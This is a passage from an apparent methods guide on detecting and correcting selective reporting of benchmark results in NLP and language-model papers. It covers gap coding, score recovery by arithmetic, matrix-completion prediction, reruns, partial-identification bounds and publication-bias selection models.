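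Selective reporting of metrics affects the excess-success test. If a study has 50% power on each of three independent metrics, it has an 87.5% chance of a significant result on at least one. The probability that 20 such studies all succeed is then about 7%, compared with about one in a million if each study had only one metric. Real metrics are usually correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but 20 successes could still reflect unreported metrics as well as unpublished studies.

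Søgaard and colleagues estimated that more than half of NLP findings with a p-value below 0.05 were probably false, even with valid metrics and no selection. They proposed a stricter limit of 0.0025, equivalent to correcting for 20 tests, but warned that this would not be enough by itself where researchers select their data or use poor metrics.

### Outcomes and venues

Some literatures use so many benchmarks and baselines that reviewers can't put the results on a common scale, but they can still count which outcomes the studies report. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,289 studies of methods that use only part of a model for each input, or send each input to one of several models or agents. These methods try to save compute without losing quality, so a full evaluation should measure both compute and quality.

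| Direction of results reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Quality and efficiency | 71.7% |
| Quality only | 21.8% |
| Efficiency only | 1.8% |
| Neither | 4.7% |

Studies that reported only quality were about twelve times as common as those that reported only efficiency. Much of this imbalance could reflect habit, since almost every NLP paper measures quality. However, 47% of studies of "soft" selection, which blends the outputs of several parts of a model and often takes extra computing, left out the effect on computing. The figure was 19% for "hard" selection, which chooses just one or a few parts. Among the studies that did report the effect, soft selection reduced computing less often (43% against 53%).

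Efficiency results were therefore missing most often where they were likely to be worse. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because authors who use soft selection mainly to improve quality never measure efficiency. Some papers had clearer problems. Mai and colleagues judged that 397 left out efficiency even though the method added computation or the authors claimed an efficiency gain, and that 184 showed results only for selected settings. However, 47.5% of all the studies reported at least one outcome that was mixed or worse than the baseline, so authors in this field often do publish unfavorable results.

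Mai and colleagues looked for publication bias by comparing studies from a named journal or conference with preprints. Studies from named venues claimed better quality more often (78.8% against 73.5%). After adjustment for publication year and type of method, their odds of claiming better quality were 1.33 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.63). Claims of lower computing costs or faster responses did not clearly differ between the groups. Reviewers who favour quality gains would produce this result, but the effect would be modest. If 40% of studies without a quality gain reached a named venue, an odds ratio of 1.33 implies that 47% of those with a gain would do so.

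Reviewers may also have selected better research, whose gains were more often real, or authors may have improved their methods during review. Language models extracted most of the data, which may have introduced errors. Two independent extractions agreed on the direction of the quality result in 89% of sampled studies. Random extraction errors would usually make a difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

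Preprints also leave out some research, because a team that abandons a failed method may never write one about it. Comparing published papers with preprints can therefore reveal selection by reviewers and editors, but not selection by authors before they post anything.

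## How to investigate the gaps in individual papers

Statistical tests on a whole literature can't identify which papers left results out, or what those results were, so a reviewer has to investigate the gaps in each paper one by one. The five steps below run roughly from least to most effort, and the early ones explain or fill some gaps, leaving fewer for the later ones. Medical reviewers developed much of the method for the first two steps, while the later steps draw mainly on machine learning.

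### Step 1: list what the authors could have reported, and code each gap

The reviewer first lists every component and metric that each benchmark had when the paper came out, because the paper could not have reported results on tasks added later. The reviewer can fairly allow authors a few months to adopt a new component if he or she sets this grace period before looking at any scores. The listed components and metrics form the columns of the score matrix, with the systems as rows.

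Every eligible paper should get a row in the review's table, even if it has no result on the component of interest. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) gives medical reviewers the same advice, because investigators may have measured an outcome that they did not report. According to the paper, a quarter of the reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, still exclude trials because they don't report the relevant outcome. If a reviewer of multilingual systems excludes every paper without a Swahili score, the review will lose the papers most likely to have hidden one.

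An empty cell in a results table should not be treated as a zero. Agarwal and Jain follow this rule in their survey of Indian models. Where they found no published score in a subject, they reported too little evidence for a comparison and drew no conclusion about how good the models were.

The reviewer then codes each gap. Kirkham and colleagues describe ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials), a system with nine codes for missing results about a treatment's benefits. The code depends on whether the investigators measured the outcome, whether they analysed it, and whether a disappointing result is the likely reason it is missing. The table adapts these codes to benchmarks and adds a tenth, J.

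| Code | What the reviewer finds | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A | The authors say there was no improvement on the component but give no score | High |
| B | The authors say the system improved on it but give no score | Low |
| C | The authors give a result that nobody can pool, such as an unlabelled bar in a chart | Low |
| D | The authors say they ran the component but give no result | High |
| E | The authors clearly ran it, and a weak score is the likeliest reason for the gap | High |
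| F | The authors clearly had the outputs but probably never scored them | Low |
| G | The paper doesn't mention the component, but similar papers nearly always report it | High |
| H | The paper doesn't mention it, and similar papers seldom report it | Low |
| I | The authors clearly didn't run it, for a reason unrelated to performance | None |
| J | The authors say they skipped it because systems do badly on it | High |

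ORBIT assigns no risk of bias to an outcome that nobody measured, which is too lenient for benchmarks. BERT's omission of WNLI, for example, depended on earlier systems' low scores, so it belongs under J. A separate column for the stated reason, such as cost, licence or faulty items, would let a reviewer treat licence gaps differently from those attributed to faulty items.

Sometimes one reported result shows that a team had the data to calculate another. Kirkham and colleagues give the example of a review of an epilepsy drug, in which all but one trial reported how many patients had at least halved their seizures, but only six fully reported how many had become seizure-free. The seizure counts needed for the first result would also have given the second. Similarly, a team that reports a classifier's accuracy must have the predictions needed to calculate F1, so a missing F1 score can be classified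 as E or F, but not H.

ORBIT has separate codes for harmful side effects, since investigators may have played down a bad result. Under these codes, a result is high-risk if the report gives it only for all groups of patients combined. A reviewer looking for weak spots, such as poor performance on a minority dialect, could likewise be suspicious of a paper that gives only an average over all dialects.

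Two people should code the gaps independently, quote the passage behind each decision and then discuss their differences. Even so, many codes will be wrong. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, coded ten asthma trials that lacked at least one of two main outcomes and then asked the investigators what had happened. For lung function, three of the four codes were correct, and the investigator for the fourth trial didn't reply. For hospital admission, only one of the eight codes was correct. In three of those eight trials, every patient was in hospital throughout, so there was no admission rate to compare, but the articles hadn't made this clear. Kirkham and colleagues say that ORBIT detects bias with high sensitivity, but the asthma example suggests that it can also raise many false alarms. A high-suspicion code is therefore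 a reason to look further and not a finding against the authors.

A reviewer can summarise the codes in the same way as *Selective outcome reporting in randomised controlled trials*, a review of stroke research that gives the share of all trials coded A, D, E or G. The protocol for *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic reviews* extends ORBIT beyond clinical medicine by setting out the codes for use on reviews of social policy.

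### Step 2: search for the missing scores

Authors often publish a score somewhere other than the main results table. The most useful places to look are these:

- Appendices and secondary tables, including experiments that test variants of the system.
- Released code. An evaluation script or log for a missing task suggests that the authors ran it, and a log may contain the score.
- Earlier preprint versions. If a task appears in the first version and has gone by the third, the authors certainly had the result, although they may have found a bug in it.
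- Leaderboards, which may list a full set of scores for a system whose paper gives only some.
- Later papers that use the system as a baseline.

A score found outside a developer's main table may belong to a different version of the system. The few long-text scores that *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* found outside four developers' main tables came from different versions, so they could not fill the gaps for the finished products. The same audit found that none of the main tables had a score on the 2024 or 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. But two of the developers reported the 2026 edition and a third reported a different competition, so a reviewer who treated their missing scores as suspicious would be misled.

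Rivals' papers can supply many of the scores missing from a model's own paper. To build their score matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos read each model's official documents, added any other models that appeared in the comparison tables, and repeated the process until they found no new ones. They then searched a fixed list of leaderboards. When sources disagreed, they used the figure from the release announcement over one from a technical report or leaderboard. That is reasonable for a matrix with one score per cell, but someone investigating omission should keep every figure and its source, because developers have the most reason to be selective in the announcement. Rivals' figures also need caution, because a team may put little effort into running a competitor's system. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that even without any bias, a change of evaluation software can move a score by more than five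 points.

If the search fails, the reviewer can ask the authors. Dwan and colleagues heard back from nine of the ten teams they contacted. They looked for current addresses in recent publications and approached the researchers' colleagues and co-authors. The original asthma reviewers had tried email with little success. One team sent Dwan and colleagues its lung-function data, which showed no significant effect.

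Asking for the score or the output files is better than asking whether the authors left anything out. Most of the Danish trial investigators who answered that question denied having unreported outcomes, even though their protocols listed them. If the team replies that it never ran the test, the gap should move to F, I or J, with a note that the only evidence is the authors' word.

### Step 3: recover scores by arithmetic

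Authors sometimes publish enough numbers to determine one they left out. Suppose that a paper on system A from the invented six-task table gives a mean of 73.3 and scores of 90, 85, 80, 75 and 60 on five of the tasks. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean over $T$ tasks, the missing score is

$$s_{\text{missing}} = T\bar{s} - \sum_{\text{reported}} s_t = 6 \times 73.3 - 390 = 49.8 .$$

A mean reported as 73.3 could be anywhere from 73.25 to 73.35. Multiplying by six tasks and subtracting the five reported scores, which total 390, puts the missing score between 49.5 and 50.1. If the five scores are also rounded, to the nearest whole number, the range widens to between 47.0 and 52.6. The method is less precise on benchmarks with many tasks. With 57 tasks and every figure rounded to one decimal place, the answer could be wrong by almost 6 points. If two scores are missing, the calculation gives only their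 average.

The reviewer also has to know how the mean was calculated. BERT-large averaged 82.1 without WNLI and had an official GLUE score of 80.5 with it. Nine times 80.5 minus eight times 82.1 gives an estimated WNLI score of 67.7, but the two averages follow different rules, so the real score could be quite different.

A missing metric is often easier to recover than a missing task. Suppose that 10% of the posts in a test set are hateful, and a paper reports that its classifier has an accuracy of 91% and finds 30% of the hateful posts (its recall). Out of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful, and the classifier finds 30 of them and misses 70. It makes 90 errors in all, so the other 20 must be harmless posts that it flagged by mistake. Of the 50 posts it flagged, 30 were hateful, which gives a precision of 60%. F1 is then

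$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.30}{0.60 + 0.30} = 0.40 .$$

A program that always answered "not hateful" would be 90% accurate, so the paper's 91% accuracy sounds much better than the F1 score it left out. Because of rounding, 91% could mean anything from 85 to 95 errors, so precision could be between 55% and 67%, and F1 between 0.39 and 0.41.

The calculation can also run backwards to show which data the authors used. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity (the share of negative items that the system gets right), and the weights are the shares of positive and negative items. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) uses this to recover the share of positive items, $\pi$:

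$$\pi = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{specificity}}{\text{recall} - \text{specificity}} .$$

If the hate-speech paper also gave a specificity of 98%, the share of hateful posts would have to be between 8.8% and 11.8%, allowing for rounding. If the share in the official test set was 20%, the reported results must come from a different set of posts or contain a mistake. This comparison could reveal an undisclosed subset even in a table with no empty cells.

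Published tools can run these checks on many papers. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a method for checking whether any set of right and wrong answers could produce all of a paper's scores. For a test set with $p$ positive and $n$ negative items, the simplest version tries every pair of counts, with 0 to $p$ correct positives and 0 to $n$ correct negatives. If no pair matches every reported score within its rounding error, either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong. The method covers 20 common scores, including F1.

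Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present *mlscorecheck*, a free software package for checking whether a paper's reported scores are consistent with each other and with the test set. In their example, a test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, and a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.4894. These scores are consistent if the system classified 81 positives and 850 negatives correctly. Changing the accuracy to 0.8474 makes them impossible, as does assuming 110 positive items. From these counts, a reviewer can also calculate metrics the paper left out, such as precision, which must be 81 out of 231, or 35%.

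An earlier tool, DConfusion, could raise false alarms because it ignored rounding and averaging. The newer method accounts for both, so it raises no false alarms if the reviewer describes the experiment correctly. It has found problems in medical imaging. More than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina used the same test images, but most ranked algorithms by scores that were not comparable because they mishandled the circular field of view.

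Fazekas and Kovács's method tests whether reported scores are possible, but NLP reviewers can use it only for some tasks. It can't check BLEU, which isn't calculated from counts of right and wrong answers. For scores averaged over several datasets, it covers accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy but not F1. Scores that pass the test may still be wrong, and the paper may have left out others.

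### Step 4: predict the missing scores from other systems

If a paper doesn't report a system's score on a task, the scores of a few systems with similar results on other tasks give some idea of how that system would have done. NLP researchers have tried this since at least 2020, when *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* estimated missing entries in tables of results without running the systems.

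Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this for recent language models. Their full collection was too sparse, so they merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%). They found that the matrix was close to "rank 2", meaning that two numbers per model, combined with two per benchmark, account for most of the pattern. One of each model's numbers reflects general ability. The other separates models by subject, with long texts and coding towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other.

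Their method, BenchPress, first stretches the percentage scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2} .$$

The first three terms are the overall average, an adjustment for how strong the model is and an adjustment for how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms capture the model's particular strengths. The method fits the $u$ and $v$ values to the known scores, then predicts a score for every empty cell and converts it back to a percentage.

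When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. Predictions were most accurate with two factors. In blocks of the matrix with no gaps, two factors also explained over 90% of the variation, but these blocks were small. The one with 13 benchmarks had only six models, and two factors can summarise almost any table that small. The error was smaller for models and benchmarks with many known scores and close relatives in the matrix. It was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions they estimated to be most reliable.

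The gaps are unevenly spread, although the standard guarantees for this kind of method assume an even spread. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, while some parts of the matrix are nearly empty. In *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2024), a similar method clearly beat simple averages until more than 90% of the scores were hidden, after which it could do worse. Over 92% of the original collection by Zeng and Papailiopoulos was empty, which is a good reason to filter it. But filtering also removes the models with the fewest published scores, and some of those may come from the most selective developers.

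How a method handles empty cells also affects its accuracy. Lin and Lin found that filling them with averages before looking for a common factor gave a rank correlation of 0.65 with held-out results, while two methods that used only the observed scores reached 0.78 and 0.82.

A reviewer can test for selective omission by checking whether predicted scores are lower for the missing results than for the reported ones. The comparison should use the predicted margin over a common baseline rather than raw scores, because authors may skip a benchmark that is hard for everyone. The reviewer should also predict each reported score with that score hidden, so that both groups consist of predictions.

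Suppose system A's authors reported only tasks 1 to 3, and the method predicts margins of +4, +2 and +1 on those tasks and −1, −4 and −5 on the missing ones. The average is 5.7 points lower in the gaps. There are 20 ways to choose three tasks out of six, and the authors left out the three with the lowest predictions, which would happen by chance once in 20 times. No test of this kind on a single paper with six tasks can give a stronger result, so the reviewer has to combine many papers. One way is to fit

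$$\log\frac{P(r_{mb}=1)}{P(r_{mb}=0)} = a_m + c_b + \beta\,\hat{z}_{mb} ,$$

where $r_{mb}$ is 1 if the score is reported and $\hat{z}_{mb}$ is the predicted margin. The term $a_m$ allows for authors who report a lot or a little, and $c_b$ allows for popular and unpopular tasks. A positive $\beta$ means that authors tend to report the tasks on which their systems should do well. They may also just prefer tasks that suit their system's purpose, so this would not prove that they had seen bad results and left them out.

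### Why the predictions can miss the bias

A clear result from this test is informative, but the lack of one is not very reassuring, because the method predicts missing scores using only reported ones. If the reported scores are too high, the predictions will usually be too high as well.

In an extreme case, this test can miss selective reporting entirely. Suppose that each score differs from what the system's other results would suggest by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that authors report only the scores that are better than expected. By the threshold formula given earlier, the reported scores are on average 4 points above expectation and the missing ones 4 points below. A method fitted to the reported scores includes this 4-point excess in its predictions for the missing scores, so it overestimates them by 8 points on average, and the test finds no difference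 between reported and missing scores. Hiding some reported scores to check the method won't reveal the problem, because its predictions for those scores are right on average.

Estimates of missing scores can also be wrong when developers specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts scores from a single number for each model's ability. Its predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and too high for several Claude models on a benchmark that uses images. If a developer reported coding scores but left out image scores, a method with only one number per model would overestimate the missing scores. Adding a second number helps only if developers have published image scores for enough similar models.

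Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured this kind of bias in music ratings. Users of an internet radio service normally chose which songs to rate. The researchers asked them to rate ten songs picked at random as well, and compared the two sets of ratings for 5,400 users. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. When the same person had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came from which songs people rated. Part of the difference arose because the service played people music they were likely to enjoy, much as a team may test its system mainly on the tasks it was designed for.

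The study also found that predictions of the random ratings improved when the method included a simple model of how people choose what to rate. A benchmark reviewer could try this too, but may not have enough data to estimate such a model. In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) tried a standard method from economics on results from Papers with Code. The method fits one equation for whether a score appears and another for the score itself, then estimates the correlation $\rho$ between their unexplained parts. A positive $\rho$ would mean that scores appear more often when they are better than the visible data suggest.

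In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate hit its limit of ±1, a sign that the method had failed. The other estimates differed in sign. One pair of image benchmarks gave +0.87, which fits selective reporting, while machine translation gave −0.90, which would mean that authors preferred to publish their worse results. Howe presents these figures as a warning, not as estimates.

The method needs a variable that affects whether authors report a score but not the score itself. In Howe's simulations with a true $\rho$ of 0.9, the method recovered the right value with such a variable but estimated only 0.14 without one. Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as candidates. Page limits seem more promising, since newer datasets may also be harder.

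Another approach is to train the prediction method on tables where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* trains a model on over a million artificial tables, some with such gaps. The model predicted benchmark scores better than a standard method on two collections and worse on two others. Those comparisons, too, can only use published scores.

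### Step 5: rerun a random sample of the gaps

Running the missing tests avoids these problems. A reviewer who can't run all of them should choose some at random, as the music study did with songs. If the reviewer picks the most suspicious gaps instead, the results will reveal little about the rest. The reviewer can reasonably draw a separate random sample from each code, so that the rare ones are represented, and then weight the results by how common each code is. Comparing the samples also tests the coding. If gaps coded G turn out no worse than those coded H, the reviewer's judgement about which gaps looked suspicious was no use.

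The reviewer should also rerun some of the reported scores, because a rerun can fall short of a published score for reasons unrelated to omission. The published score may depend on a favourable instruction, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found with embedding models, or whoever does the rerun may make a mistake, as MTEB's maintainers did at first with the BGE models. If the reviewer can't come close to a system's published scores, the reruns on the missing tasks are weak evidence.

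Suppose that a group of papers reports an average margin of 5 points over the baseline. The reviewer's reruns give +3 on the same tasks and −2 on the missing ones, a difference of 5 points. Comparing the published +5 with the −2 would give a difference of 7 points, but 2 of those points reflect differences in set-up or luck, because the margin on the reported tasks also fell from +5 to +3 in the reruns.

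To find the missing score as the authors would have seen it, including any good or bad luck with the questions, the reviewer should use the original test questions and, if possible, the original trained system. New questions are better for measuring how good the system is, but they remove some of the luck that may have influenced what the authors chose to report.

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the margins within each group and $\delta$ is the difference the reviewer wants to detect, the number of reruns needed in each group for 80% power is about

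$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 3-point difference between missing and reported scores takes about 63 of each, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 23 of each. These figures assume that the results are independent. Gaps from one paper provide less information than the same number from different papers, so it is better to sample from many papers.

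Some reruns will be impossible because the team never released its system or the data are private. The reviewer should list these separately and not replace them with easier cases. Teams that release their systems know that others can check the missing tasks, which may make them less selective about what they report than teams that don't. A sample of released systems could therefore underestimate selective reporting in the literature as a whole.

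## How to draw conclusions when results stay missing

Even after a thorough search and a round of reruns, most reviews will still be missing some results. A reviewer can calculate how much these could change the conclusion, or add assumptions about them until only one answer fits the data. Each assumption makes the answer more precise but also easier to dispute.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach assumes only that the missing scores lie somewhere on the scale. If $m$ of a system's $T$ scores are missing and every score must lie between $L$ and $U$, the system's mean lies between

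$$\frac{\sum_{\text{reported}} s_t + mL}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sum_{\text{reported}} s_t + mU}{T} .$$

The earlier limits on GPT-5's SWE-bench score came from this formula. The economist Charles Manski set out the approach in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with it because its conclusions are as credible as possible. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) applies it to comparisons of two systems that rank items for users.

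In the six-task table, hiding tasks 4 to 6 leaves system A with scores of 90, 85 and 80. Its mean over all six tasks could then be anything from 42.5 to 92.5. The baseline's mean is 76.3, so we can't tell which system has the higher mean. If the baseline's scores on those three tasks were missing too, A's average margin could be anywhere from −48.3 to +51.7.

Collecting more papers doesn't narrow the bounds on an average score if the new papers have the same gaps. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that this problem differs from sampling error and calls for better data, such as data with fewer missing values. If 60% of papers on multilingual systems give no Swahili score, the bounds on the average Swahili score are 60 points apart, whether the review covers 50 papers or 5,000.

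According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide. Worst-case bounds also fail when the scale has no fixed ends. For example, if a paper doesn't report how much faster its system runs, the missing figure could be any size.

The bounds assume that the reported scores are accurate, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own scores may be optimistic and that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points. If each of A's three reported scores could be wrong by 3 points, the interval for its mean grows by 1.5 points at each end.

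### Narrowing the bounds

A reviewer can often learn more from the break-even point, which is how far A would have to trail the baseline on the missing tasks to lose its overall lead. A's margins on tasks 1 to 3 add up to 10 points, so it loses the lead if it trails by more than 3.3 points on average on the other three. This requires no assumption about the missing scores, and a reader who knows how similar systems do on those tasks can judge whether such a loss is likely.

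Stated assumptions narrow the interval itself. The next table assumes that the baseline's scores are all available.

| Assumption about tasks 4 to 6 | A's average margin over all six tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and 100 | −33.8 to +16.2 |
| A also never beat the baseline | −33.8 to +1.7 |
| A also never trailed by more than 20 points | −8.3 to +1.7 |
| A's average margin was the same as on tasks 1 to 3 | +3.3 |

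The second row follows if the authors reported every task that A won. The 20-point limit in the third row needs evidence, such as reruns of similar systems. The last row treats the missing results as random and gives a single number, which is 6.3 points away from A's true margin of −3.0 and puts the wrong system ahead. The true margin lies inside all three intervals.

Knowing why results are missing can also help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV in Malawi, where records showed why a person's HIV status was missing. Using these reasons gave narrower bounds than treating all missing statuses alike. A benchmark reviewer could use the gap codes from the previous section in the same way.

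For example, suppose the paper on A cites a missing licence for omitting task 4 but gives no reason for omitting tasks 5 and 6. The reviewer might assume that A's margin on task 4 was within its reported range of +1 to +6, and keep the limits of −20 and 0 for the other two. A's average margin would then lie between −4.8 and +2.7. A actually lost task 4 by 2 points, so the assumption was wrong. The interval still contains the true average of −3.0, but only because the limits on tasks 5 and 6 are loose.

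### Ranking systems with different gaps

Bounds become unwieldy when a review compares twenty systems and each is missing scores for different tasks. Himmi and colleagues developed a method that ranks such systems without estimating the missing scores.

The method first converts the scores on each task into a ranking. If X beat Y on a task and nobody tested Z, three complete rankings are possible, with Z first, second or last. Z is above X in one of the three and above Y in two, so the method credits Z with one third of a win over X and two thirds of a win over Y. More generally, an untested system gets $r/(n+1)$ of a win over the system that came $r$-th among the $n$ tested ones. Two untested systems each get half a win against the other.

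The method then adds up each system's wins over the other systems across all tasks and ranks the systems by their totals. This is a Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points based on their rank on each ballot. Because the method uses only the order of the scores, it can combine metrics on different scales, such as BLEU and accuracy.

Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores at random from four collections, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, and comparing the new ranking with the one from complete data. When they deleted between 5% and 40% of the scores, the rank correlation was more than 0.1 higher than with simple averaging. Across trials with light and heavy deletion, the two methods ranked the same system first only 10% of the time on GLUE and 52% of the time on GEM, a collection of text-generation tasks.

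Deleting results at random can't show what happens when authors remove their losses. In the six-task example, system A beats the baseline on three tasks, and its three missing results count as half a win each, so it leads by 4.5 wins to 1.5. With complete data, the two systems tie at three wins each.

A system that isn't tested on a task always gets credit for exactly half of the available wins. Leaving out a task therefore helps any system that would have finished in the bottom half and hurts any that would have finished in the top half. An author who knew this could use it to decide which results to omit.

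The method's confidence intervals don't solve the problem either. If two systems have met $z$ times, the interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2z}}$$

on each side of the estimated share of wins, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. At $\delta = 0.1$, this is 62 percentage points after three comparisons and about 5 after 500. More comparisons narrow the interval even if authors chose them because their systems won.

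### A real pattern of gaps on complete data

Lin and Lin tested what happens when a score's value affects whether it is missing. They took scores for 30 model configurations on BIG-bench, the large collection of tasks from which BIG-bench Hard comes, and kept a quarter of those scores. They then ranked the models by overall ability and compared that ranking with scores on tasks they had set aside. The average rank correlation was 0.17 when they chose the scores at random, 0.11 when high scores were much more likely to be kept, and 0.07 when low scores were. In the test that favored high scores, a score one standard deviation above its task's average had about seven times the weight of an average score in the draw.

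Lin and Lin invented those rules for deleting scores, so they ran a second experiment with real gaps from WildScores, the matrix of developer-reported scores in which about 10% of cells are filled. They matched each of 143 BIG-bench tasks with the WildScores benchmark with the most similar description, using each benchmark only once and ignoring the scores. They then drew 30 WildScores models at random and deleted the BIG-bench scores wherever those models had gaps. They repeated this 24 times.

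The average rank correlation with the held-out tasks fell from 0.23 to 0.08. When Lin and Lin shuffled the missing scores among tasks but kept the same number missing for each model, it fell to 0.11. Most of the drop therefore came from having so few scores, and a little came from which benchmarks developers actually report together. The correlation was low even with complete data, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about better benchmarks.

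Lin and Lin transferred the gaps without looking at scores, so their experiment can't show whether WildScores developers omitted their worst results. They call that bias "unidentified", meaning the available data can't determine its size. If developers did omit their worst results, this would add error that the 0.08 doesn't include.

### Weights and selection models

Another approach is to estimate how likely each result was to appear, then give more weight to the kinds that seldom do. For example, a review might find 30 papers with a statistically significant gain, averaging 3 points, and 10 without one, averaging half a point. The plain average is 2.4 points. If non-significant results are a third as likely to appear as significant ones, each of the 10 papers counts as three, and the average falls to 1.75. If they are a tenth as likely, it falls to 1.1. Reviewers can't tell from the published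 papers alone which figure is right. The method also can't correct for kinds of results that never appear, because there are no examples of them to weight.

Weighting works best when analysts know how the data came to be observed. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses it for platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where popular models take part in many more contests than obscure ones and the operator can count how often each pair met. In medicine, trial registries list studies whether or not they are published, so statisticians can estimate how likely a registered trial is to be published, but NLP has no comparable registry.

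Even knowing the exact probability that each result was recorded doesn't help if that probability leaves out whatever caused the selection. Howe simulated data in which an unobserved factor strongly influenced both the outcome and the chance of recording it, then checked prediction intervals that should have contained 90% of outcomes. Where outcomes were seldom recorded, an ordinary method's intervals contained 64%. Weighting by the exact probability of recording, given the observed variables, reduced this to 43%, because the weights gave most influence to the few recorded cases in that region, which were the most unusual ones.

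A selection model tries to describe this hidden link. The best-known one in medical research is due to the statistician John Copas and resembles the method from economics that Howe tried on Papers with Code. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, set out its equation. Study $i$ appears only if $Z_i$ is above zero, where

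$$Z_i = \gamma_0 + \frac{\gamma_1}{s_i} + \delta_i .$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard error of the study's result, $\gamma_0$ sets how easy it is to publish any study, and $\gamma_1$ sets how much easier it is to publish a precise one. The last term, $\delta_i$, is random. Its correlation $\rho$ with the chance error in the result is positive if lucky results are more likely to be published. In a simpler family of models, the chance of publication rises with the result divided by its standard error.

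Published studies seldom contain enough information to estimate all these quantities at once, so analysts often set some of them to a range of plausible values and check how far the average moves. Testing whether there is any bias is also difficult. The model's selection parameters drop out when there is no bias, so the standard test behaves irregularly, as *Testing for publication bias in meta-analysis under Copas selection model* (Duan, Piao and colleagues, 2020) explains. The form of the bias matters too, as the title of *Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* (2020) states.

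Copas and Dan Jackson proposed a way to avoid choosing a precise model. With $N$ published studies and $M$ unpublished ones, the share published is $p = N/(N+M)$, and the bias in the average is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2} \times \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p} ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ covers both chance error and real differences between studies. If every study has the same $\sigma$, the first fraction is simply $\sigma$. The second is the threshold formula from earlier in a different form, because the bias is greatest when only results above a fixed threshold appear.

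The next table assumes 20 published papers, each with a $\sigma$ of 2.5 points.

| Unpublished papers | Share published | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 50% | 2.0 points |
| 80 | 20% | 3.5 points |

If the published papers report an average gain of 1.5 points, 12 unpublished papers would be enough to account for all of it. Readers may find it easier to judge whether 12 failed attempts are plausible than whether a value of $\rho$ is.

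The Copas–Jackson bound assumes that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that this assumption fails under some of the simpler selection models, and they developed a wider bound for such cases. The assumption should matter less on a shared benchmark, where results have similar precision.

### What corrections changed in other fields

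*Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) corrected more than 68,000 meta-analyses for this bias. Its method combines several models. Some assume that the chance of publication changes at particular levels of statistical significance. Others model a link between a study's result and its standard error, as Egger's regression does. Models that predict the data better get more weight. For each meta-analysis, the method started with even odds that there was a real effect.

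| Field | Meta-analyses | Median probability of an effect, uncorrected | Corrected | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 327 | 99.9% | 29.7% | 2.16 times |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 99.8% | 70.7% | 1.78 times |
| Psychology | 605 | 98.9% | 55.7% | 1.39 times |
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0% | 29.7% | 1.62 times |

In economics, correcting for publication bias moved the typical meta-analysis from near certainty that an effect existed to evidence against one. In medicine, the correction changed the probability of an effect much less, partly because the typical meta-analysis had found little evidence of one before the correction.

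Bartoš and colleagues caution that real differences between studies can produce the same patterns as publication bias. They couldn't check the corrected figures against the unpublished results. Their survey didn't cover NLP, so a reviewer shouldn't divide benchmark gains by 1.39 or 2.16. The method would also be hard to apply to much of NLP, since many papers omit standard errors and shared test sets cause the same problems as they do for funnel plots.

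### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

A developer may have tested several private variants and published only the best, and the number tested is usually unknown. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many variants the developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing.

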